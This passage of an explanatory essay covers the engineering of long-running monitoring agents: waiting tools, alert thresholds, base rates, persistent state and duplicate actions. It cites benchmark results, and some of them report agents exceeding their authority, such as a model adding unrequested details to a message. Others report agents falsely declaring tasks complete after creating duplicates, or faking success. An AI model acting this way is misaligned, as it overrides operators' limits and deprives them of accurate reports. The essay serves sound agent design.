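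On SentinelBench, the choice of model affected success over ten minutes far more than the choice of waiting tool did. Replacing sleep with wait_for gained GPT-5.4 seven tasks, whereas replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 gained 27 when both used wait_for. The tool did have a large effect on cost, but the success results don't support the claim by Maldaner and colleagues that waiting strategy matters as much as model choice, which they made in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, the blog post that announced the benchmark.

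### Forty minutes

The tool made more difference when the wait was longer. The researchers slowed the scripts to a quarter of their speed, so that tasks could last up to 40 minutes, and ran GPT-5.4 again.

| GPT-5.4, up to 40 minutes | wait_for | sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost per task | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

With sleep, the median cost rose about fourfold, in line with the length of the wait, and one task cost $31.15. With wait_for, the median only doubled, though one task still cost $10.59. Most failures with sleep were again early exits. The agent with wait_for was slightly more likely to miss an event and keep waiting until the end. Overall, wait_for is the better tool, but its typical failure is harder for an operator to notice, because an agent that stops early at least sends a message.

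Forty minutes is much shorter than the months for which the research group wants its agent to run. SentinelBench's tasks are also easier to judge than the group's. Nearly all their conditions are objective, such as a number, a name or a topic, and they stay true once met. An email remains in the inbox, so an agent that overlooks it at first can still find it. No task has a condition that holds only briefly, such as a share price dipping below $500 for a minute. In one task, it was unclear whether messages about a broken checkout page counted as reports of a payment failure, so the SentinelBench researchers replaced the messages. This makes the test fairer, but real watch conditions are often ambiguous, as in "when a new paper changes the picture".

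The timing in SentinelBench is also artificial. It lacks the regular patterns of real sources, such as arXiv's evening announcements, which a good agent could learn.

Twenty never-triggered tasks are also too few to measure a low error rate. GPT-5.4 with wait_for failed one of them, so its true error rate could be below 1% or above 20%. An agent that runs every morning would raise a few false alarms a year at 1%, but more than one a week at 20%.

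Newer models have overtaken all three that Microsoft tested, but stopping early is still a problem. In October, *Async-RBench* (2026) compared nine agents' performance when results from their helper agents arrived at different times and when they arrived in batches. All nine did worse with separate arrivals, averaging 26.0% success compared with 29.7% for batches. In some transcripts, the main agent finished before it had used all the results it needed.

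### Waiting for a day

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, extended the wait to 24 hours with a simulated clock. In their test, an agent waits for a job on another computer to finish and then reports a six-character code that the job returns. One small commercial model played every agent. The researchers, who work at the software company Corvic AI, compared five designs:

- An agent that checks every 15 minutes and keeps its whole history.
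- An agent that checks just as often but sees only the job's current status.
- An agent that waits inside a single tool call, as wait_for does.
- A plain script that watches the job and calls the agent once, when the job ends.
- Corvic's own design, the Agent Board. The agent writes a note on a shared list saying what it is waiting for, then stops running. When something happens, a second model reads the notes and wakes whichever agent was waiting for it.

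| Mean tokens per task | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, whole history | 273 | 925 | 152,025 |
| Checks, current status only | 198 | 626 | 11,881 |
| Single tool call | 288 | failed | failed |
| Plain script | 203 | 204 | 212 |
| Agent Board | 915 | 922 | 923 |

The single tool call failed because Hunt and colleagues assumed that a call would time out after an hour, a limit they didn't measure. Any harness will have a timeout, so an agent may have to call wait_for repeatedly during a long wait.

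The plain script was the cheapest design for any wait of an hour or more, and it beat the researchers' own product, a result they report prominently. A script is enough for a job that either has or hasn't finished. The board, however, accepts conditions written in prose, which a plain script can't interpret.

To test how well a model matches events to such conditions, Hunt and colleagues built 300 boards, each with four to seven waiting tasks. On 250 of them, the event met one task's condition, and the model woke the right task 241 times. It missed the other nine, or 3.6%, and never woke the wrong task. Keyword matching missed 132 of the 250, mostly because the event and the note described the same job in different words. It also woke an agent on three of the 50 boards where the event met no task's condition.

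These conditions were still easy, since each note named the job it was waiting for. A rate of 3.6% is serious for this kind of error because an agent that nobody wakes may wait forever. A timer that always wakes the agent after a set period would limit the damage.

The board also addresses wait_for's gap at the start of a wait. When an agent begins to wait, the second model checks whether the event has already happened.

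### Changes while the model is thinking

An agent that has stopped waiting can still act too late, because the world keeps changing while the model reasons. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark from Meta, showed how much this can matter. It tested agents on a simulated phone whose clock keeps running while the model works. In one timing task, the agent has to message the colleagues the user is meeting that day to ask who will order the cab, then order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

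GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on the timing tasks. It scored 2.3% on them with low reasoning and 5.2% with minimal reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking had the best timing score, 8.5%. When the researchers reran the tasks in a mode where thinking took no simulated time, GPT-5 at high reasoning rose to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore explains much of the failure, but GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the tasks in this mode. Some tasks also called for several actions at nearly the same moment, which the test's one-step-at-a-time harness couldn't manage.

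These scores date from September 2025, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no later entries as of June 2026. In October 2026, *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported higher scores on a smaller set of the tasks. Agents built on the same simple loop passed 21.9% to 28.1% of the timing tasks, depending on the model. The best system passed 37.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. Its helper agents can pause in the middle of a job and ask a coordinator for a new goal or different tools. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, the system did no better on timing than the simple loop, and several other multi-agent systems did worse. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 32 timing tasks, so 37.5% would be 12 successes. Newer models seem to be better at timing, but their scores can't be compared exactly with those from 2025 because the task sets differ.

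A more recent design keeps watching the screen while the model reasons. An agent that operates a computer usually takes a screenshot, reasons, clicks, pauses for a fixed time and takes another screenshot. If a dialog box appears during the reasoning, the click may land on the wrong thing. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, very small model, NightWatch, which watches the screen at ten frames a second. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the page is still loading, and ordinary code acts on the answers.

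If a dialog, an error or a different page appears, the code cancels the agent's reasoning and restarts it from the current screen. If the target of a click has moved or vanished, the code discards the click. After an action, it wakes the agent as soon as the screen has settled, rather than after a fixed pause. Because a page may stop changing for a moment while it loads, the researchers trained NightWatch on recorded frames, labelling a frame as settled only if nothing changed shortly afterwards.

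In one colour-matching game, the agent chose the cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the model took to produce its click. NightWatch detected the change, the code discarded the click, and the agent's next click was correct.

On 100 ordinary desktop tasks, NightWatch cut the time spent outside reasoning by a third, from 197 to 133 seconds per task, with the larger of two models. Reasoning takes up most of the time on a task, so total time fell by only 8%. The success rate stayed about the same. On 49 web tasks where the page changes by itself, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with the larger model and didn't change with the smaller one. Since scores varied by four or five points between runs, the improvement may be partly luck.

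Another design lets the model keep reading while it reasons. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) tested this on 34 tasks in which the agent watches a computer system's logs for faults such as network delays. The agents were about as accurate as ones that alternated between reading and reasoning, and significantly faster. But one model, Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, reasoned so long about unrelated matters that it fell behind the logs. Its accuracy was below 10% until the researchers told it to reason briefly and consider only problems with resource use.

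NightWatch can't make the model reason faster. If the screen changes faster than the model can produce an action, every action is out of date before the agent carries it out. The preprint group doesn't have this problem, because its sources change slowly. It could still benefit from the check for a settled page, since an agent that reads a list of papers before the list finishes loading may conclude there is nothing new.

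## Deciding whether an event matters and whether to act

Once the agent has loaded the full list of new papers, it has to judge whether each one meets the watch condition, whether it matters to this operator, and whether to stay silent, report the paper, ask about it or act on it. A CAR-T trial in children might be important to the field but of little use to a group that treats only adults. A trial in adults might matter a great deal to that group, but if the agent isn't sure it has read the results correctly, it would do better to ask the group leader than to email the clinicians.

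A model can understand an event and still misjudge what it means for the user. In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) tested agents that update a user's timetable based on their chats. In one case the user, Jerry, said he would no longer attend an activity, so the agent should have deleted it from his timetable. Models often just removed Jerry from the list of participants and left the activity on his timetable.

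For the third judgement, *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides the options into silence, asking, assisting (for example with a draft the user can reject) and acting. Silence leaves the agent free to act later, when it may know more. A question is mainly worth asking if some answer would change what the agent does next. Expected benefit can't replace permission, so the agent shouldn't send an email if the group leader hasn't allowed it to send them.

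### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that acting would be right, meaning that the paper meets the condition and matters to the group. Let C_false be the cost of acting when it would be wrong, and C_miss the cost of staying silent when acting would be right. Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, acting then costs (1 − p)·C_false and silence costs p·C_miss, so the agent should act when

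(1 − p)·C_false < p·C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss).

Suppose that missing an important trial costs the group $100. A line about an irrelevant paper in the group leader's morning notes wastes $2 of reading time, so the agent should add the line whenever p, the probability that the paper matters, is above 2/102, or about 2%. A mistaken email telling two clinicians that remissions are shorter than they thought might cost $400 in wasted work and lost trust, so the agent should send it only when p is above 400/500, or 80%. If the agent estimates p at 30%, it should add the paper to the notes but not email the clinicians.

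*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives a threshold of this kind for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the user's email and offered to schedule meetings. The paper then adds the option of asking the user, which produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

In the preprint example, suppose asking the group leader a question costs $2 whether or not the paper matters. Asking is better than silence when p is above 2%. Acting is better than asking only when (1 − p)·$400 is less than $2, so the option to ask raises the threshold for acting alone from 80% to 99.5%. If the leader answers slowly, and the delay costs another $20 whenever the paper matters, the threshold falls to about 95%.

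Horvitz points out that the harm from a mistake also depends on the user's situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and failing to interrupt when the user would want it does more harm when the user is in a hurry. LookOut let users set how much harm each mistake does, or set the two thresholds themselves. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it took the smaller step of opening the calendar at the right week. The preprint agent could similarly mark a paragraph of the summary as possibly out of date when it isn't confident enough to rewrite it.

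### Why most alerts about rare events are wrong

Suppose 1,000 papers appear each day and two of them are relevant. The agent detects 95% of relevant papers and raises a false alarm on only 2% of irrelevant ones. Each day it sends

- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alerts, on average, and
- 998 × 0.02 = 19.96 false ones.

Only 1.9 of about 21.9 alerts are right, or 8.7%. Catching every relevant paper would raise that only to 2 out of 22, or 9.1%. To make half its alerts right, the agent would have to cut its false alarms from 2% of irrelevant papers to 0.19%.

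In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one in every 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a detector far more than the detection rate does. People tend to overlook this because they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

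The research group's agent reads forty abstracts a day. If only one paper a month changes the group's understanding, the events it looks for are even rarer. With the same error rates, it would send about 24 false alerts a month and 0.95 true ones, so fewer than 4% of its alerts would be correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent does with the alerts. An alert with a 4% chance of being right is above the 2% threshold for a line in the notes but far below the 80% threshold for an email to the clinicians. Before emailing anyone, the agent needs better evidence, which it can look for in the full text. If it read all 22 flagged papers from the 1,000-paper example in full, with the same error rates as in the first check, it would keep 1.8 true alerts and 0.4 false ones on average, so 82% would be right. This assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is optimistic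 when one model does both, because an exaggerated claim in the abstract may well appear in the full text too.

### How well agents choose when to intervene

"False alarm rate" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is the share of time steps needing no action at which the agent acted anyway, which Li and colleagues call the *false detection rate*. Some other researchers use the term for the share of alerts that are wrong. In the example with 1,000 papers, treating each paper as a time step, the first rate is 2% and the second is 91%. Li and colleagues also use a *missed need rate*, the share of time steps needing action at which the agent did nothing, which is 5% in this example.

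ProEvent, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built, has 1,249 synthetic chats in which people arrange, change and cancel events. At each time step the agent reads the new messages and decides whether to add, change or delete anything in the timetable. The wording of the instructions made a large difference to one model, DeepSeek-V3.2:

| | False detection rate | Missed need rate |
|---|---|---|
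| Standard instructions | 96.5% | 21.9% |
| Told to be more proactive | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| Told to reason first about whether to respond | 26.5% | 8.5% |
| Human | 0% | 1.6% |

With the standard instructions, the model changed the timetable at almost every step where it should have left it alone. Telling it to consider whether any response was needed reduced both unnecessary changes and missed ones, so the model hadn't just become more reluctant to act. GPT-5.1 had the lowest false detection rate of any model, 24.0%, but got the entire timetable right in only 26.7% of cases, compared with 90.5% for humans.

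Newer models still intervene too much. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 400 invented situations with simulated email, calendar, chat and payment apps, and 20 annotators judged 8,000 of the responses. They found 72.9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's responses acceptable, the highest share of any model, followed by 69.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Of the 3,575 responses they rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far.

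An agent could exceed its authority by adding a few words. In one situation, the agent had authority to send a message containing only "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had retrieved the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive. Reminders more often gave too little help, which was the fault in 53% of those that came at the right time but that annotators still rejected.

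Models that intervene less often don't always respond better. At the same moments in the same situations, Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 percentage points more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and its share of acceptable responses was 14 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its share of acceptable responses was 15 points lower because it often acted when it should have stayed silent. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of intervening more.

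Agents also gave better reminders when they had looked at the evidence. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders when the agent had opened a relevant record or file, and 40.8% when it hadn't. The gap shrank to about nine percentage points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moment and allowed for differences between models. This supports having the preprint agent read the full paper before it emails anyone.

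Every HALO situation includes a need that eventually requires help, so the results don't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone during a month when nothing happens. SentinelBench comes closer to measuring this because it includes tasks in which the trigger never occurs.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a design in which the agent must ask before acting. The agent watches a simulated phone with read-only tools and can either wait or propose a task. It gets the tools to carry out the task only if the user, played by GPT-5-mini, accepts. On the 143 tasks of the benchmark, PARE-Bench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed a task in 12.8% of turns, and the simulated user accepted 78.2% of its proposals. GPT-5 proposed tasks more than twice as often, in 28.1% of turns, and the user accepted 70.2%. GPT-5 completed 37.4% of the benchmark tasks,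 compared with 42.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Many of the weaker models' proposals came too early. An agent might offer to schedule a meeting from an email when the user had seen only the start of it in a notification. The simulated user would then ignore the offer and open the email. It responded this way to 74.7% of the proposals from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and 17.8% of Claude's. The preprint agent could make the same mistake by asking the group leader to approve a change to the summary without attaching the passage from the paper that justifies the change.

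Both larger models are more than a year old, so the success rates are out of date. The variation between runs may be a more lasting concern, because a monitoring agent usually gets one attempt at each event. Claude succeeded at least once in four attempts on 60.8% of the tasks, but succeeded all four times on only 18.2%.

### Building the threshold into an agent

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built an agent that estimates two probabilities: that the user needs help, p_need, and that the user would accept the help if offered. It intervenes when the probability of acceptance is at least

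C_false/(C_false + p_need·C_miss).

If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50% when the user certainly needs help and 83% when there is only a 20% chance that they do. The agent reasons more slowly before deciding when the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. With this method, 78.8% of alerts were correct, compared with 71.1% when the agent always decided quickly and 75.2% when it always reasoned slowly.

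Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on ProactiveBench, a set of recorded events from coding, writing and daily life. In the main comparison, 22.9% of PRISM's alerts were wrong, compared with 50.2% for an earlier model trained for the same purpose and 27.6% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model PRISM learned from. Three language models decided by majority vote which alerts were right. When human experts judged instead, they found 25.9% of PRISM's alerts and 29.7% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong.

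The threshold works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the papers to which the agent gives an 80% chance of mattering do matter. When Fu and colleagues applied the adjustable threshold to an untrained model's raw estimates, it did worse than a fixed threshold of 50%. It caught 72.4% of the events that needed help, compared with 92.4% for the fixed threshold, and more of its alerts were wrong. A model's estimate of 90% is therefore a poor basis for sending an email until somebody has compared its past estimates with what happened. With one important paper a month, the research group would need a long time to collect enough cases, so testing the agent on several years of old papers would be better.

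A separate model can also make the decision. Su and colleagues explain that with NightWatch, the small screen-watching model, fixed rules compare the model's probabilities with thresholds, which keeps the reason for each interruption easy to inspect.

*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that represents a person's activity as a network. The network links each event to the files, applications and web pages involved, so repeated edits to one file are connected. The model predicts whether the latest event calls for help and which linked items are relevant. A language model writes a suggestion only if the small model predicts that help is needed.

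The small model took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, while two language models that answered yes or no took 40 and 79. It also ranked events better. Given one event that required help and one that didn't, it scored the first higher 73.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the best language model and 50% for guessing. Adding the small model improved the suggestions of all 14 language models that Liu and colleagues tried, but most of the gain came from other parts of the system. Choosing when to make a suggestion, rather than making one at every event, raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 3.2 points out of 100.

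These results show that a language model isn't always needed for the first decision. The language models making that decision had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so we can't conclude that a small model would beat a current frontier model. The test also made alerts easy to justify, since about 24% of its events required a suggestion and only about 14% ruled one out. For the preprint agent, important events are closer to one in a thousand. At that rate, a small model that is right 73.8% of the time about which of two events matters more would either send the group far too many alerts or miss a good part of what it needs.

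### Vague conditions

An operator who writes "tell me about anything urgent" leaves the model to decide what counts as urgent, how sure it should be and how disruptive an interruption would be. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the agent made a mistake, because two members of the same group could read the same email and disagree about whether it was a false alarm. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this problem in HALO, noting that a borderline response could be useful to one user and intrusive to another.

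Some evidence suggests that explicit wording helps. In ProEvent, GPT-5.1 often failed to act when a message implied a change without stating it, as in "invite the same people". On a selection of these failures, replacing indirect phrases with direct ones, such as people's names, raised the share of required changes it made from 56% to 76%. Adding a reminder to update the timetable raised it to 88%. For Qwen-3 32B, the reminder did not improve this measure, and direct wording made it worse. Li and colleagues changed the messages the agent read rather than its standing instructions, so their results only indirectly support writing a precise watch condition.

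The group leader could replace "when a new paper changes the picture" with "when a clinical trial reports a median remission at least two months shorter or longer than our summary gives". The agent's errors would then be easy to count, but it would miss a report of an unexpected and dangerous side effect, which is the kind of paper for which the group wanted an agent with judgement. A sensible compromise is to use the vague condition for the morning notes, where mistakes do little harm, and the precise one for emails to the clinicians. The leader could also give the agent a dozen old papers, each with a verdict and a reason, including some that looked important but weren't.

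### How many alerts people can take

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many false alarms to respond more slowly or stop responding. Axelsson believed that a security officer whose alarms were mostly false would quickly learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. Axelsson did not measure this, but cited security lore that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when staff are used to hearing it go off for no reason.

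Fatigue changes the threshold calculation because a false alert also makes people more likely to miss a later true one. The agent that catches 95% of relevant papers sends 20 false alerts a day. If the group leader ends up opening only a quarter of its emails, the leader sees about 24% of the relevant papers. A stricter agent catches 80% and raises false alarms on 0.1% of irrelevant papers, which amounts to one false alert a day. If the leader opens nine in ten of its emails, the leader sees 72% of the relevant papers, three times as many as with the first agent. These opening rates are invented, but they illustrate why C_false should include the attention that a false alert takes away from later alerts.

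The benchmarks can't measure the burden of repeated interruptions. HALO evaluates each moment separately, with no record of earlier interruptions, and Nathani and colleagues note that their simulated users, played by GPT-5-mini, may not reproduce human fatigue. An agent tuned to do well on these tests may therefore interrupt people too often in real use.

The case for frequent alerts is that people can correct a false alarm but seldom notice a missed event. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. The agent learns how people respond to its alerts, but when it sends none, it has no record of whether anyone needed help. If it learns only from complaints, it will probably send fewer and fewer alerts, and its operator may mistake this for improvement. Missing a trial that should change a patient's treatment could also do far more harm than a year of unnecessary emails.

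The argument for staying silent is that people's attention is limited and that the agents tested so far err mainly by doing too much. An agent can also postpone the decision to alert someone. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is expensive, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. The preprint agent could hold a doubtful paper until the weekly meeting, by which time a second group may have reported the same result.

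For the research group, frequent alerts are easier to justify where people can skim them than where they interrupt people. The agent could list every paper above the 2% threshold in notes that the leader reads when convenient, with the most likely ones first, and send emails only about the few it has read in full. A long list can also cause fatigue, so the leader should raise the threshold if the notes start to go unread.

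The group also needs a way to find out what the agent has missed. It could read the papers just below the threshold, or slip a few old papers that it knows to be important into the agent's daily list and see whether the agent reports them. Either would be more productive than reading a random sample of rejected papers, which would reveal very little. In the example with 1,000 papers a day, the agent misses one relevant paper every ten days, so someone who read 100 of a day's rejected abstracts would have about a 1% chance of finding one.

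## What is kept between runs, and how it fails

If the preprint group left one session open for months, the session would soon run out of room. If an abstract takes about 400 tokens, forty a day would add 16,000 tokens to the transcript and fill a million-token context window in about two months, even if the agent never opened a full paper. The essay *Long-running Agents* adds that models get steadily worse as the window fills, well before they reach the limit. The computer also has to restart occasionally, after an update or a crash, and loses anything held only in working memory.

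An agent that works for months is therefore a series of short runs joined by stored state. The essay uses Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

### The parts around the model

In the preprint agent, the five parts that Anthropic's guide lists could work like this:

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
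| Event inbox | "The 07:00 timer went off", a clinician's reply | The next event for a run to handle |
| Timers | "Look for the trial's follow-up data on 1 April" | An event on that date |
| Memory | Notes, the list of handled papers | The text that a run needs |
| Permissions | The group leader's rules | Whether the agent may take an action |
| Outbox | A finished email | The sent email and a record of the result |

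Anthropic recommends an inbox because, when each source starts the agent directly, events that arrive together can start overlapping runs, and a crash can lose an event. Suppose the morning timer goes off just as a clinician writes, "please stop sending me mouse studies". Both events start runs that load the same notes, and the run that saves last may overwrite the other's changes. With an inbox, both events go onto a list, usually a database table, and a background program hands them to the agent. If it hands them over one at a time, the runs can't overlap. The inbox also tracks each event's status. If the harness marks an event as finished only after the run has saved its results, an event whose run crashed will still be on the list after a restart.

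Timers need the same protection, because a restart erases a countdown in a program's working memory but not a date saved in a database. The model can also fail to set a timer. *Building Autonomous Agent Infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent that planned its next task but, for the third time in a week, didn't create the calendar event that would have started it. Its human collaborator had to point this out. A harness could catch the mistake by checking, before a run ends, that every planned follow-up has a date.

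The outbox separates deciding to send an email from sending it. The model puts the finished email in the outbox, and ordinary code sends it and records the result. After a crash, the harness can check which emails were still waiting.

### A fresh session or a lasting identity

Claude Code routines start a new session for every trigger. Anthropic says the prompt must be self-contained because the run is autonomous. Each run starts from a new copy of the code repository's main branch, unless the prompt specifies another branch. The agent saves its changes to separate branches by default, so the next morning's copy wouldn't include an updated list of handled papers. The agent would then treat every paper in its date range as new. To prevent this, the group leader would have to name the right branch in the prompt or keep the list in a connected service.

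Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a developer guide from a company that hosts software, describes the other design. Each agent has a permanent name and its own small database, and the platform sends every event for that name to the same agent. The platform wakes the agent, loads its saved state, and puts it back to sleep after about two idle minutes. A sleeping agent uses no computing power. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, about 100 are running at any moment. Saved state, schedules and checkpoints survive sleep and crashes, but variables in memory, running timers and unfinished web requests are lost.

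The agent's lasting identity is stored in the database, because the model still begins each call with only the text the harness gives it. Cloudflare suggests three ways to rebuild the context after a long wait. The harness can replay the whole conversation, which is simple but expensive. It can load a short note, written before the agent went to sleep, that says what the agent was waiting for and what to do with the result. Or it can load a plan with the current step marked, which Cloudflare considers the most robust.

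Fresh sessions suit the group's morning check, which has one trigger a day. They also limit some mistakes, since a misunderstanding in Tuesday's transcript is gone on Wednesday unless the agent wrote it down. A lasting identity is more convenient once clinicians start replying at odd hours, because all the replies reach the same stored state. But it accumulates old notes and finished tasks, so Cloudflare recommends cleaning these up regularly.

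Some newer systems separate the parts further. AI Engineer (2026), a conference summary of a talk about Anthropic's redesigned system, describes a harness that stores nothing, a permanent log of events, and separate containers where the tools run. If the harness or a container fails, the log survives. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) distinguishes this log from the context window. The full history can therefore stay in the log while the harness shows the model only part of it.

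Maintaining all this takes a lot of work. The company Every used to run dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines. According to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), the agents needed constant monitoring, manual repairs after crashes, and frequent new logins when old ones expired. The company then moved to Anthropic's hosted service.

### The same email twice

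Suppose the preprint agent finds the trial with shorter remissions and emails a clinician at 07:04, but the machine crashes before the harness saves a record of the email. At 07:10 the harness restarts, finds the morning's event unfinished and begins the run again. The agent finds the same trial and emails the clinician a second time.

Saving "sent" before sending would prevent the duplicate, but then a crash between the two steps would mean that the clinician never hears about the trial. A better method is to give each intended email a unique identifier and save it with the status "about to send". After the email service confirms, the harness changes the status to "sent". On restart it looks up the identifier:

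- If there is no record, the harness never tried to send the email, so it can go ahead.
- If the status is "sent", the harness skips it.
- If the status is "about to send", the email may or may not have gone out.

The identifier should come from things that stay the same after a restart, such as the paper, its version number and the recipient. The text of the email won't work, because the model may word it differently the second time. The harness also has to compare identifiers before it sends anything.

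*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a general form of this method. The software records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again, skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record. This also prevents the preprint agent from judging the same papers twice and perhaps reaching a different verdict.

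The record narrows the uncertain period to the few seconds between "about to send" and "sent". It can't eliminate that period because the harness can't save its own record and make an outside company send an email in one indivisible step. The harness could check the Sent folder, but an empty folder doesn't prove that the first email failed, because it may still be on its way.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of checking can solve this. Suppose a request to send an email gets no reply. If the request was lost, the agent has to repeat it. Let T be the longest the agent will wait before doing so. If the request was only delayed and takes effect after T, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost until then. It therefore repeats the request, and the email goes out twice. A longer wait can still fail, because the delay could be longer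 too. The agent would need to know the maximum possible delay, which few services publish.

Services can solve the problem by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can resend the request with the same key until it gets a reply. The payment company Stripe accepts such keys, but the simulated email service in Li's tests, which Li based on common industry practice, does not.

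Li ran 25,930 trials in which agents used six simulated services and some requests went wrong. Four of the models faced the same faults under two sets of rules. Under one set, only a payment service and one social network accepted keys, and under the other, every request that needed a key could carry one.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates, few services accept keys | Duplicates, all accept keys |
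|---|---|---|
| It took effect but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| It was delayed and took effect later | 61% | 9% |
| It reached the service twice | 74% | 7% |

When a reply was lost, the strongest models checked before trying again and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. The same approach failed when requests were delayed. In the tests with a fixed delay, the original request took effect after 90 seconds and the Sent folder lagged by another 120, so the email appeared there only after 210 seconds. An agent that gave up on a reply after 30 seconds and then waited out the two-minute lag would check at 150 seconds and find nothing. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed request created a duplicate. Longer waits helped, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of cases.

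When keys were available, agents duplicated delayed requests only if they had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt. None of the 432 repeats with the original key produced a duplicate. A harness should therefore create the key itself and reuse it on every attempt.

Two of Li's other results are relevant to harness design. Automatic retries, a common default in software, lowered the share of trials in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated requests before the model had any sign of a problem. The strongest models also created fewer duplicates on services that gave them no way to check (13%) than on those that did (28% to 31%), because they usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check but relied on out-of-date answers when they could.

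These figures show how agents respond when a request goes wrong, but not how often real agents send duplicate emails, because the services were simulated and Li chose the faults. The agents' reports were also unreliable about what had happened. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 trials that produced a duplicate.

An operator who can't rule out both errors has to choose the cheaper one. The calculation is the same as for alerts. If q is the probability that the first email went out, C_dup the cost of a duplicate and C_lost the cost of no email at all, the agent should send again when

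q < C_lost/(C_lost + C_dup).

If a second email wastes $2 of the clinician's time and a lost one costs $100, the agent should send the email again unless it is more than 98% sure that the first one went out. It could add a line saying that the email may be a repeat. If the agent is unsure whether a payment went out, it should usually stop and ask, because a duplicate payment does more harm.

Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), an experimental harness, treats incoming and outgoing requests differently. An incoming request carries an identifier, so a user who submits it again after a crash gets the original job back. Earendil can guarantee this because the harness controls both the list of identifiers and the jobs. When a crash interrupts an outgoing tool call, the harness repeats the call only if that is safe, as it is for a bioRxiv search but not for sending an email. Otherwise, it tells the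 model that the call was interrupted.

### When nothing arrives

The group leader can see a duplicate email, but other failures produce no email, just like a quiet week. If the agent's login expires, the website may return a login page, where the agent finds no new papers. If the site's owner redesigns the page, a script that looks for the list in its old place finds an empty one. If the run never starts, it leaves no output to read.

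Runs can fail to start for ordinary reasons. Anthropic limits how many routines an account can start in a day and rejects any more until the limit resets, unless the organisation pays for extra usage. AgentKit Works' *How do I get an AI agent to run on a schedule*, from a company that sells add-ons for agents, warns that a closed laptop "silently loses that day". It also warns that if a scheduled run can't find its instructions, the model improvises and produces a result that looks like success.

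The group can't rely on unusually long silences to detect a broken agent. If papers that change the group's understanding arrive at random, once a month on average, 37% of months will have none, and so will one three-month period in twenty. The agent could be broken for three months before anyone had good reason to suspect it. But it reads about forty abstracts a day, so if the count is zero on an ordinary weekday, the group has reason to suspect a fault that same morning.

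The harness should therefore send a regular status message that includes this count, such as "Run finished at 07:06. Read 40 of 40 abstracts. Newest posted yesterday. No emails sent." Ordinary code should write the message from its own records, because Li's agents often reported success after making a mistake. A separate program should alert the group leader if the message hasn't arrived by a set time, because people are slow to notice a missing email. That program has to run on a different machine so that closing one laptop doesn't stop both.

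A count still can't show whether the model judged the papers properly. A planted paper, like those for finding missed events, can test this. It could be an invented abstract that clearly meets the watch condition. The simple checks and the planted abstract catch different faults:

| Fault | Sign of life | Count of items | Planted abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
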